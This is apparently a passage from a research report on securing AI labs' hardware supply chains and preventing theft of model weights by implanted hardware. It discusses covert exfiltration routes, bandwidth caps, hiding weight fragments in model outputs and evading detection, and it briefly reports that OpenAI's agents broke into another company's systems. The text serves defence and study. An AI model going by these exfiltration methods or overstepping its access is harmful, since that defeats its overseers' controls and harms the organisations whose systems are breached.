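Thiergart and colleagues write in the draft SL5 standard that the program isn't available to private companies, such as AI labs, unless they are contracting for the government. They add that it could be useful for some components if the government cooperated. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, describes the program as guaranteeing access for the government's "typically low volume needs."

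The program can't supply Blackwell accelerators because its established plants can't make the chip, not because of the volume required. Each accelerator has two dies of roughly 800 square millimeters, and a standard wafer has room for about 65 dies of that size. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators therefore needs 200,000 dies, or about 3,100 wafers if every die works. A large commercial plant processes that many wafers in a few days.

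### Testing what arrives

Around 2020, senior Pentagon research officials began arguing that the military should assume any factory could be hostile and rely on evidence about the chips themselves. Some of the laboratories needed to gather that evidence already existed. In 2015, on instructions from Congress, the Pentagon had set up the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a network of military and intelligence laboratories that weapons programs can ask to check software and chips for flaws and tampering.

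In 2022 the NSA, working through JFAC, published three levels of assurance for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). Buyers configure these chips after delivery, so the factory's staff can't easily tell which ones will end up in a missile. Program managers choose a level based on how much harm a subverted chip could do. They must then counter a list of threats, including counterfeit chips, altered design software and swapped configuration files, with stricter measures at higher levels. Meeting a level shows that engineers dealt with the listed threats, but it doesn't prove that the chip is free of tampering. An AI lab could use the same method for accelerators, but it would need different requirements because an accelerator's circuits are fixed at the factory, where staff know the chip is for AI.

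US research agencies have also funded work on hardware Trojans. In 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a program in which one team planted Trojans in test chips and others tried to find them, as the Bochum researchers later did. In 2011 IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, began work on splitting production between an overseas foundry that makes the transistors and an American plant that adds most of the wiring, so that the foundry's staff see only part of the circuit. In 2016 IARPA set a goal of imaging one square centimeter of a 10-nanometer chip in 25 days. At that speed one machine would need 200 days for a single 800-square-millimeter die, and the published laboratory X-ray instruments are far slower.

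DARPA's SHIELD program had the more modest aim of exposing counterfeits. Its researchers worked on tags 100 microns across that could be attached to a chip and read wirelessly. The tags would contain encryption and sensors, but they would not reveal a Trojan added at the factory that made the chip.

NIST has the most practical answer for a company receiving a truckload of servers. Its project on validating the integrity of computing devices, completed in 2022 with Dell, HP, Intel and others, works like this:

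1. The manufacturer records the machine's components in a signed certificate tied to a security chip inside the machine.
2. The buyer's software lists the components it finds on delivery and compares them with the certificate.
3. The buyer repeats the comparison while the machine is in use.

Checking a machine's components against the manufacturer's list would reveal a swapped drive or network card. It would probably miss an added implant that does not report an ID to the software, and it relies on the manufacturer to provide an honest list. NIST demonstrated the method on laptops and ordinary servers, so someone would still have to extend it to accelerators, switches and optical modules.

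The method suits large clusters. At eight accelerators per server, 100,000 accelerators arrive in 12,500 servers. If each server took a technician ten minutes, the whole delivery would take about 2,100 hours, roughly one person's working year.

### Banning suppliers

Congress and the executive branch have several ways to exclude a supplier from federal purchasing:

| Power | Who is named | When it applies | Whom it binds |
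|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 of the 2019 defense act | Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, all Chinese | Since August 2019 for federal purchases and August 2020 for contractors' own use | Agencies, and contractors throughout their business |
| Section 5949 of the 2023 defense act | The Chinese chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC | From 23 December 2027 | Agencies and the firms that sell them electronics |
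| Orders under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) | Acronis, a Swiss-based software company, in 2025, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, in 2026 | When an agency issues the order | The agencies covered and their contractors' work for them |

Section 889 affects more of an AI lab's systems than the other programs do. A lab with a federal contract can't rely on Huawei equipment for any important system, even one that has nothing to do with the contract. Section 5949 would be harder to comply with, because the listed chipmakers' products can be inside other companies' power supplies and controllers. About half of the American companies in a Commerce Department survey published in December 2024 did not know where their chips came from.

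A lab with no government business can ignore most of these programs. According to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), the order against DeepSeek doesn't stop private businesses from using its products. However, a presidential order on bulk-power equipment may apply to a private data center, depending on the equipment and its foreign connections, according to WilmerHale.

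A ban can rest on security risks without a finding that someone planted a backdoor, as with the DeepSeek orders. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security objected that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China and could pass federal employees' entries to the authorities there. The department also cited vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. These are sensible reasons to keep the app off government phones. The order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's technology.

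The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders against DeepSeek without explaining them, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The government may have classified evidence, but outsiders can't learn anything about DeepSeek's products from unexplained orders. Acronis was the first company publicly subject to a FASCSA order, almost seven years after Congress passed the law. The list is so short that a supplier's absence from it is no evidence that the supplier is safe.

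Auditors have found that bans are also hard to enforce. According to Legal 500's guide *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), contractors must make a "reasonable inquiry" and report any DeepSeek product within three business days of finding it. The government therefore depends on contractors to look for these products. In July 2023 the General Services Administration's inspector general reported that the government's main purchasing schedules still offered telecommunications equipment prohibited under Section 889, partly because the agency relied on sellers' declarations.

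Products that are not banned can also pose security risks. In July 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that in one year Army and Air Force staff had used government payment cards to buy more than 9,000 commercial products with known security vulnerabilities, spending at least $32.8 million, mostly on printers.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used these powers against Anthropic, an American AI lab. US defense and intelligence agencies had been using the company's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

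On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. Formal designations followed under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In March the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked the government's measures and noted that nobody had ever applied the label to a domestic company. In April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

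The courts' final rulings went in opposite directions, largely because the two laws define the risk differently:

| | Section 3252 of the defense code | Section 4713, part of FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage the product, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
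| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | Unlawful (California, 27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026) |

The California judge also found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She wrote in US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that a four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale. The main argument had been that Anthropic would have backdoor access to Claude after installation. The government backed away from this, and the judge found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

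The D.C. Circuit majority took a broader view, holding that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The judges also gave weight to Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). They had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but said the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the words around it. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a restriction it disliked.

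The majority had a legitimate concern, because a military that builds a supplier's model into its operations needs to know that the supplier won't change what the model does. Judges also normally defer to officials on national security. But the concern is about what a supplier might do, and neither court found that Anthropic had sabotaged Claude. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* records that the Justice Department also told the California court that the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a military national security system. Allowing that would be strange if officials believed the model itself was compromised.

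Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

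If the majority's reading survives, designations will become even less informative about hardware, because nearly every server and accelerator vendor can push firmware updates and so could meet the definition. Someone assessing a lab's suppliers would have to find out why the government designated a company before treating the designation as evidence.

### NIST's guide to supply-chain risk

The draft SL5 standard refers to NIST's Special Publication 800-161 for most of its hardware supply rules. This guide to managing supply-chain risk, last substantially revised in 2022, advises organizations to identify their most critical components, keep an inventory of suppliers, assess them regularly and write security requirements into contracts. It is written for any organization, and nobody issues certificates for following it.

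Thiergart and colleagues rely on the guide for supplier reviews, spare sources, counterfeit prevention and physical inspection. They want inspectors to X-ray critical components, analyze their materials and test them electrically before first use and periodically afterwards. They also want suppliers to pass contract requirements down to the fourth and fifth tiers, but a lab's contracts stop working at that depth.

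The draft goes beyond the guide by requiring labs to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Testers would confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation reports are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests are good at finding broken security features, but an implant designed to leave those features alone would pass all of them. The draft also doesn't say how large the sample should be, and a small random one could easily miss a few altered units.

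Federal agencies have had similar advice from NIST for years and have been slow to follow it. In December 2020 GAO checked 23 civilian agencies against seven basic practices for managing supply-chain risk in information technology. No agency had fully carried out all seven, and 14 had carried out none. GAO made 145 recommendations. The Pentagon did better in a 2023 review, with four practices fully implemented and three partly. A lab with a smaller bureaucracy might move faster, but these figures are a reason not to accept a written policy as proof that someone is following it.

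NIST is also working on guidance specifically for AI data centers. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* describes NIST's draft Special Publication 800-239 as an analysis of the threats and challenges that later guidelines will have to address, so the draft doesn't yet give testers much to check against.

### What an AI lab could use

Here is how the three approaches would work for a cluster of 100,000 leading-edge accelerators:

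| | Accredited suppliers | Product testing | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 3,100 wafers, far beyond the program's usual orders | Automated checks on all 12,500 servers, laboratory work on a few samples | No limit |
| Cost | Tens of billions of dollars for a new leading-edge plant | Staff time, plus the chips destroyed | Paperwork and sometimes dearer suppliers |
| Speed | Years | Minutes per server, months or years per chip | Days to check a list, longer to replace parts |
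| Leading-edge chips | Not from the established trusted plants | Feature tests work, but imaging lags behind | Little effect, since the banned firms don't make them |
| Foreign fabrication | Rules out the current suppliers | Works wherever the chip was made | Excludes only the named firms |

NIST's signed component records are the easiest part of these programs to adopt. A lab could require them when buying servers, ask that they cover network cards and accelerators as well as drives and memory, and check every server against its record on arrival. A lab that rents its machines would need the cloud provider to do this and share the results.

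The list of banned companies is free to use and is a reasonable minimum. Labs might also copy the Pentagon's practice of accrediting each stage of production separately. Several labs could pay one organization to visit packaging and assembly plants under a common set of rules. However, DMEA relies on government contracts and security clearances to enforce its rules, and a private group wouldn't have these.

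The Trusted Foundry program could supply small chips that guard the cluster, if the government agreed. Neither the security chip that checks a server's firmware nor the hardware that would limit how much data can leave the building needs the latest process. About 2,700 chips of 25 square millimeters fit on a wafer, so one for each of the 12,500 servers would take about five wafers. An accredited plant could make those on an older process, and the program was built for orders that small. The accelerators would still come from Taiwan.

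## Testing whether a compromised machine could leak the weights

Since a lab can't buy its accelerators from a factory it controls, it could assume that some of its machines already contain an implant and test whether one of them could get the weights out. If none could, the lab would have prevented the theft without having to find the implant. The argument has three premises:

1. An implant that steals weights has to send data somewhere.
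2. The lab can list every route by which data could leave.
3. The lab can limit the traffic on each route and measure whether the limit holds.

If these assumptions are true, a tester can learn a lot without opening any chips. A limit on the data sent over a cable works the same way whatever is sending it, so the tester can send the data himself and doesn't need to know what a real implant looks like.

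*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits Greenblatt with proposing upload caps in 2024. The caps work because a model's weights are much larger than the text it writes. RAND requires hardware limits on output at SL4, but its experts disagreed heatedly about them. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

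### What the draft SL5 standard requires

Thiergart and colleagues want the network where a lab develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models to be air-gapped, with no outside connection. Inside it, the machines that handle the weights directly would sit in "weight enclaves," each within a single facility, and would run only tested and signed code. A hardware device would cap how fast data can leave each enclave.

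If the network covers several sites, the traffic between them passes through two encryptors in a row, made by different companies. If the inner one is compromised and leaks its key in the data it sends, the outer one encrypts that data again, so someone tapping the cable can't read it. If the outer one is compromised, it handles only data the inner one has already encrypted. An attacker therefore has to defeat both, although a compromised inner device might still signal through the timing of its traffic.

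The draft requires racks that process the protected models to have shielding that weakens radio signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of 10 billion. It also requires periodic exfiltration tests, in which staff try to get data out, but each lab chooses how often to run them. Thiergart and colleagues list as open questions what the bandwidth limit should be and whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

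The lab cannot serve the public from this network because of the air gap. If it also offers the same model to customers from ordinary data centers, a thief can steal it there. The draft is mainly for a lab whose best model is more valuable for internal research than for sale.

### A 2-terabyte file at 1 megabit per second

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 megabit per second it would take 16 million seconds, about 185 days, to send. The thief may not need the whole file:

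| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 2 terabytes | 185 days |
| The weights, compressed 16 times | 125 gigabytes | 11.6 days |
| The weights, compressed 100 times | 20 gigabytes | 44 hours |
| A smaller model | 100 gigabytes | 9.3 days |
| The smaller model, compressed 16 times | 6.25 gigabytes | 14 hours |
| Ten pages describing a training method | 30 kilobytes | a quarter of a second |
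| An encryption key | 256 bits | under a thousandth of a second |

The compression ratios come from Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Companies usually compress models by a factor of about two to four, because the compressed model has to run efficiently. A thief can compress the weights much further and repair the damage afterwards with some extra training. A small model with 1.5 billion weights, compressed to about one bit per weight and then repaired, scored 54.9% on a standard multiple-choice test, down from 56.5% before compression.

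A model with 7 billion weights did much worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per weight, though it got only a twentieth as much repair training. The strongest compression in these accuracy tests was about 28-fold, which lowered the small model's score by eight points. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models compress better, perhaps 160-fold for one with 70 billion weights, but they measured only how closely its weights could be reconstructed, not how well the model then performed. A lab should plan for 16-fold compression; 100-fold is still speculative. The thief would also have to compress the weights inside the enclave, and someone might notice the computing work.

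A key is useful only to someone who has the encrypted file. The draft requires labs to move large files between enclaves on encrypted drives, so a thief could copy a drive in transit and would then need only the key. A bigger gap in the argument concerns the ideas behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these ideas are compact and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, so no practical limit on data would contain them.

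Brown and colleagues also show that a slow theft can still succeed. The limit gives the lab more time to notice a theft, but this only helps if someone is watching the traffic. If the lab has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a 185-day theft succeeds about 16% of the time, and an 11.6-day theft about 89%. With the 0.1% that Brown and colleagues assume, even the 185-day theft succeeds 83% of the time.

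The time needed to steal the weights also depends on how many enclaves hold them. If three enclaves hold the same weights and each has its own 1-megabit limit, a thief with implants in all three could take a third of the file from each and finish in 62 days.

### Radio, power lines and sound

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) is a survey of the ways data can leave a data center without using its network. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. These are some of the rates that researchers have reported, with the time each would take to send the 2-terabyte file:

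| Route | Reported rate | Full file | Compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from ordinary memory chips, through 15 cm of concrete | 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 116 days |
| Power line, using only software | 1 kilobit per second | 507 years | 32 years |
| Ultrasound through 6 meters of air | 180 kilobits per second | 2.8 years | 64 days |
| Ultrasound through 6 cm of steel | 17 megabits per second | 11 days | 16 hours |
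| Magnetic signal through a metal cage | 40 bits per second | 12,700 years | 790 years |

The ultrasound demonstrations used purpose-built equipment, which an inspector would have a fair chance of spotting. All the figures come from short-range demonstrations, and the thief would need a receiver close by, which could be another implant in a machine with an outside connection or a device carried by a person.

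MIRI argues that physics limits every such route. According to the Shannon–Hartley theorem, the most data a channel can carry is

*C* = *B* · log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *B* is the range of frequencies available, *S* is the power of the signal and *N* is the power of the noise. Shielding lowers *S*, and a jammer raises *N*. To hold a channel with a gigahertz of frequencies to 1 kilobit per second, the lab has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Even 100 decibels of shielding might not achieve that alone. A 1-watt signal weakened that much could still be about 25 times stronger than the natural noise across those frequencies, so against a transmitter that strong the lab would also need a jammer.

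Shielding an AI rack to 100 decibels is also hard, because the enclosure needs openings for a lot of air, power and optical cable. MIRI therefore suggests cheaper metal enclosures combined with jamming, sensors and unannounced inspections. Filters on the power cables have to let electricity through, and they also let through signals in the kilohertz range. MIRI estimates that the 64 power cables of an eight-rack unit could together carry 640 kilobits to 4.3 megabits per second this way. At the upper figure, the full file would leak in 43 days, much sooner than a thief could send it through the official exit. MIRI thinks that deliberate noise on the cables could cut the leak to tens of bits per second per cable.

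MIRI claims that the list of possible routes is finite and that a defender can cover all of them. The claim comes from a three-week project that asked for criticism of the list, so the list is a good starting point for a tester but may be incomplete. The conclusion also doesn't transfer directly to a lab. MIRI's case is inspectors checking a country that has signed an AI treaty, which loses if they catch it cheating even once, whereas a spy who loses one implant can try again. MIRI says that guarding a secret is harder, since the defender fails after a single mistake.

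### Permitted outputs and repairs

A lab can't block the results that its researchers need, and a compromised server could hide pieces of the weights in them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a check to detect such hidden data. A language model picks each word partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second server, isolated from the first, reruns the model with the same seed and flags words that an honest run would have been unlikely to pick. On a 30-billion-weight model, the check limited a thief to less than 0.5% of the traffic. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model undetected would take more than 200 days, compared with about a day without the check.

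One author works at Anthropic, which is a reason to think that labs take the problem seriously. Compressing the weights by a factor of 16 would cut the time needed to leak them from 200 days to under 13. The check also fails if the second server is compromised. The check works best with a bandwidth limit, which counts hidden bits along with all the others.

An implant can also store the weights on a part until a technician removes it for repair. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites data suggesting one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of GPU use. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about 48 failures a day. If one failed part contains enough storage, a technician could carry out all the weights in a single visit, regardless of any limit on cable traffic. Thiergart and colleagues want cleared staff to escort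 visitors continuously, but an escort can't see what is stored on a card that leaves. The lab could destroy failed parts on site, though vendors often want them back under warranty.

### The limiter's own supply chain

The device that limits bandwidth could also be compromised during manufacture. It could work correctly in every test, then let through more traffic than the limit allows after a particular pattern of traffic. The draft asks labs to diversify their suppliers where feasible, especially for critical components, but it requires two devices in series from different makers only for the encryptors. A lab could sensibly do the same with limiters and put a separate meter outside them.

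Limiters are still much easier to secure than accelerators. A limiter can be a simple chip that never needs new firmware, and an accredited American plant could make it. A lab could afford to destroy a quarter of the limiters it buys in order to inspect them. MIRI suggests setting the electronics in clear resin with reflective particles and having inspectors record the pattern the particles form. Anyone who opened the device would disturb the pattern, but this wouldn't reveal a change made at the factory.

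A smaller protected area would have fewer exits to guard. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a "secure weight module," a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the computing with them and offer only a minimal interface to everything else. RAND recommended something similar in 2024. The module is still a proposal, and a lab would have to trust whoever made it.

### Sabotage

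Containment does nothing against an implant that ruins the training run instead of stealing the weights. Such an implant can act on a preset date without an incoming signal. Although the draft SL5 standard aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft, its limits on outgoing data help only against theft.

The lab might detect tampering by recomputing a random sample of training steps on machines from another supplier and comparing the results. If an implant corrupts one step in 10,000, checking 30,000 random steps gives about a 95% chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰) of rechecking at least one bad step. In a run of a million steps, that would add about 3% to the computing bill. But the lab also has to recognize the bad step. As Rinberg and colleagues note, identical runs of the same model often give slightly different results because of rounding, and a careful saboteur would keep his changes within that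 range.

### What an ordinary tester can measure

Most of these tests need no access to chip designs or secret intelligence. To check the bandwidth limit, a tester puts a machine inside the enclave, sends data out as fast as possible for an hour and measures how much arrives outside. If the limit is 1 megabit per second, no more than 450 megabytes should get through. The tester should repeat this from many machines at once and with unusual types of traffic, and also after a power cut, to check that the limiter doesn't fail open. RAND's SL4 requires both automated and manual attempts to steal the weights, and the tester can use a dummy file for these.

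MIRI suggests testing the shielding by switching on a transmitter inside the enclosure and measuring the signal that gets out. If the enclosure reduces a 1-watt signal by 100 decibels, a tenth of a billionth of a watt is left, which ordinary radio receivers can detect. Testing in the kilohertz range takes more specialized equipment. Power lines need a similar test with a signal generator. The tester can also trace every cable, look for wireless devices and try to walk out with a drive.

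If a cluster passes the test, that is strong evidence that the weights could not have leaked through the routes tested on that day. It is only weak evidence about routes nobody thought of, and the test doesn't cover sabotage. The tester also needs the real cluster, running normally, and a lab might hesitate to let outsiders try to steal from it.

### The cost to research

Monitoring the traffic that leaves a data center is cheap compared with the hardware inside. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the researcher nacicankaya estimates that devices to watch traffic between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the center's price, and that watching its internal traffic would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%. MIRI puts the materials for its enclosures, filters and jammers at $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price.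 That excludes guards. But taking apart ten racks to look for hidden parts would cost tens of millions of dollars each time.

Lost research time would probably cost more. If a thief had compressed the weights to a sixteenth of their size, the lab would have to lower the limit to about 32 kilobits per second to keep the file from getting out within a year. That is roughly 1,000 tokens of plain text a second, or the output of 20 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. A lab with thousands of agents would have to keep most of their work inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only summaries. They also ban interactive coding in the enclaves, so a researcher with a quick question about the weights would have to write a program, get it tested and signed, and wait for the answer.

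Training one model across several sites may become impossible. The sites normally have to combine their results after every step, often every few seconds, and each exchange can be as large as the model. A 2-terabyte exchange would take 185 days at 1 megabit per second, so the draft proposes that the lab send it on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work with one delivery a day. A 90-day run would then have about 90 exchanges instead of hundreds of thousands.

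## Who could test an AI lab, and who holds the evidence

A tester with the lab's permission and some equipment can check whether weights could leak out of a cluster. Checking the hardware itself is harder, because the tester needs design files, factory records and shipping logs that belong to other companies. In the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they examine the labs' models, not their servers.

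### What each company or agency knows

The contracts between these companies are mostly secret, so the table describes usual practice. The terms for a particular server may differ.

| Who holds evidence | What it knows | Whom it may tell | What would make it share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Layout files, firmware source, each chip's public key | Its foundry and some partners, under confidentiality agreements | Large orders that depend on it, or a law |
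| Foundry | What it actually made, wafer by wafer, and who had access | The chip designer and hardly anyone else | A request from the designer |
| Contract manufacturer | Board files, substitute parts, test results by serial number | The company that hired it | A contract clause agreed before the order |
| Shipper and customs | Where a crate was and when, its weight, and any official inspection | The shipper can tell the sender and the buyer; customs can mostly tell other agencies | Payment for tracking data; a court case for customs files |
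| Hyperscaler | Delivery records, rejected boards, repair history | Its auditors, and customers who sign a confidentiality agreement | A very large customer, or a regulator |
| Lab | Outgoing traffic, attestation results, its own incidents | Almost anyone, except where its vendors' contracts forbid it | Public commitments, investors or a law |
| Intelligence agency | Which suppliers rival services target, and its own operations | People with a clearance and a need to know | A judgment that a warning is worth the risk to its sources |

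To show that somebody altered a server in transit, a tester would want the server's board, which is probably in a hyperscaler's building, and a photograph of that board from the contract manufacturer. The server maker could cheaply have the manufacturer photograph every board and file the pictures by serial number. This would be much harder after the boards had shipped.

A competitor would learn almost nothing from a chip's public key or a hash of its official firmware, but a layout file would reveal the chip's whole design. A sensible tester would therefore collect the less sensitive records from everyone before spending a year negotiating for the secret ones. Nvidia could also compare an image of a suspect chip with the layout and report whether they match, without sharing the layout. The tester would then have to trust Nvidia's answer, even though Nvidia would have strong reasons not to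 disclose a mismatch.

An intelligence agency may have the most useful evidence, such as a report that a rival service has recruited someone at a particular factory. American agencies have a formal duty to warn people whom someone intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap, but this duty doesn't cover tampered servers. They can choose to brief a company's employees who have security clearances, but they might prefer to leave an implant in place and watch it, as Bloomberg said officials did with Supermicro's servers.

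Civilian agencies could share more information, but they have lost capacity. Brackett (2026), in the Atlantic Council policy brief *Supply chain*, cites funding problems at CISA and the dissolution of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that investigated major breaches. She also argues that policy on trusted AI infrastructure will stall until people agree on criteria for evaluating such infrastructure.

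### Five kinds of tester

| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Stages it can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial red teams | Whatever the lab's contract allows | Strong on networks and software, usually weaker on chips | The lab pays them and may hire them again | Installation onward |
| Hardware reverse-engineering laboratories | Units they buy or receive | Very good at taking chips and boards apart | Fairly good, though chip companies are often their customers | The finished product, but not how it got to the lab |
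| Hyperscaler and vendor teams | Design files, supplier records and the machines | Probably the best outside government | Poor, since they would be judging their own employer | Most stages, though not inside other companies |
| National agencies | Secret intelligence and legal powers | Probably the best on implants | No sales to protect, but some agencies tamper with hardware themselves | Potentially any stage at home, fewer abroad |
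| AI evaluators | A lab's models, documents and some staff | Strong on models, with little published work on hardware | Varies, and the lab chooses them | Almost none |

A red team attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for the labs, is a natural candidate because it knows the subject. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. But a red team can examine only what its customer can give it access to, and a lab that rents its servers can give access to very little of the hardware.

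Reverse-engineering companies, such as Canada's TechInsights, take chips apart and sell what they learn. They could examine an accelerator for a tester, but they would need machines from the AI lab's racks to find tampering that happened in transit.

In *Security*, a talk to AI researchers and policymakers, Thiergart (2025) suggested red teaming by the intelligence community as one form of government support. An agency that has built implants knows what to look for and can draw on secret reports about suppliers. A US agency's participation would reassure an American lab more than a French one, since the best-documented cases of hardware interception are the NSA's own. The public would probably learn at most that a test had taken place.

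A combination of testers seems better than any single one. An agency or a red team could choose suspicious machines, a reverse-engineering laboratory could take them apart, and the vendor could supply the reference files. Britain's Huawei laboratory had some of these features, but setting it up took the government's power over the telephone market, and nobody has similar power over Nvidia on behalf of AI labs.

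### Public cases: none found

We found no public assessments of an AI lab's hardware supply up to the end of November 2026. A lab could have commissioned one under a confidentiality agreement, which would leave no public trace. Companies such as NCC Group review device firmware, so the subtitle of Osborne's article on AI hardware, "The silicon nobody is auditing," is slightly overstated. However, those reviews cover a product, not the hardware a particular lab received.

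Eclypsium's demonstration of altered weights on an Nvidia platform is the closest case to a test of an AI lab, but the company didn't examine any lab's machines. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, Eclypsium said the protections' effectiveness "depends on how they are configured and used." Only a test on a lab's real cluster could show how that lab has configured them.

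Labs had meanwhile begun to open up in other ways. In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Later that month they and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to use independent external auditors or evaluators. These are the main arrangements that followed:

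| Evaluator | Lab | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models | Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management |
| Accenture, a consulting company | Anthropic | Models, their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intended) and safeguards |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, over four months |
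| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in one large training run, and OpenAI's monitoring |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of alignment, over six weeks |

None of the announced assessments covers servers, suppliers or deliveries. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* limits the program to alignment, safeguards and monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists materials assessors may receive, including model versions saved during training, source code, training data and technical documents. Purchase records would be an unusual addition to that list, though the accord's promise of outside auditors does not seem to rule them out.

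This is a reasonable choice of subject, since OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, but it means the public shouldn't take "independent evaluators" as a sign that someone has looked at the hardware.

The terms of these programs also give some idea of what a hardware tester could expect:

- **Access to people.** OpenAI lets Apollo Research talk to employees whom it has approved in advance. If others approach Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. A hardware tester would want to hear from repair technicians and warehouse staff, many of whom work for the cloud provider, so the lab couldn't approve them even if it wanted to.

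- **Use of what people say.** Apollo can publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. A technician's remark about an odd-looking board would fall under this rule.

- **Redaction.** CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* described Anthropic's right to redact METR's reports as limited, covering areas such as customer data and some details of model architecture. Three weeks later METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how much they depended on the missing evidence.

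A hardware report would probably be more heavily redacted, because much of the evidence would belong to Amazon or Nvidia and the lab may have no right to release it. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a Reuters report that some contracts already bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

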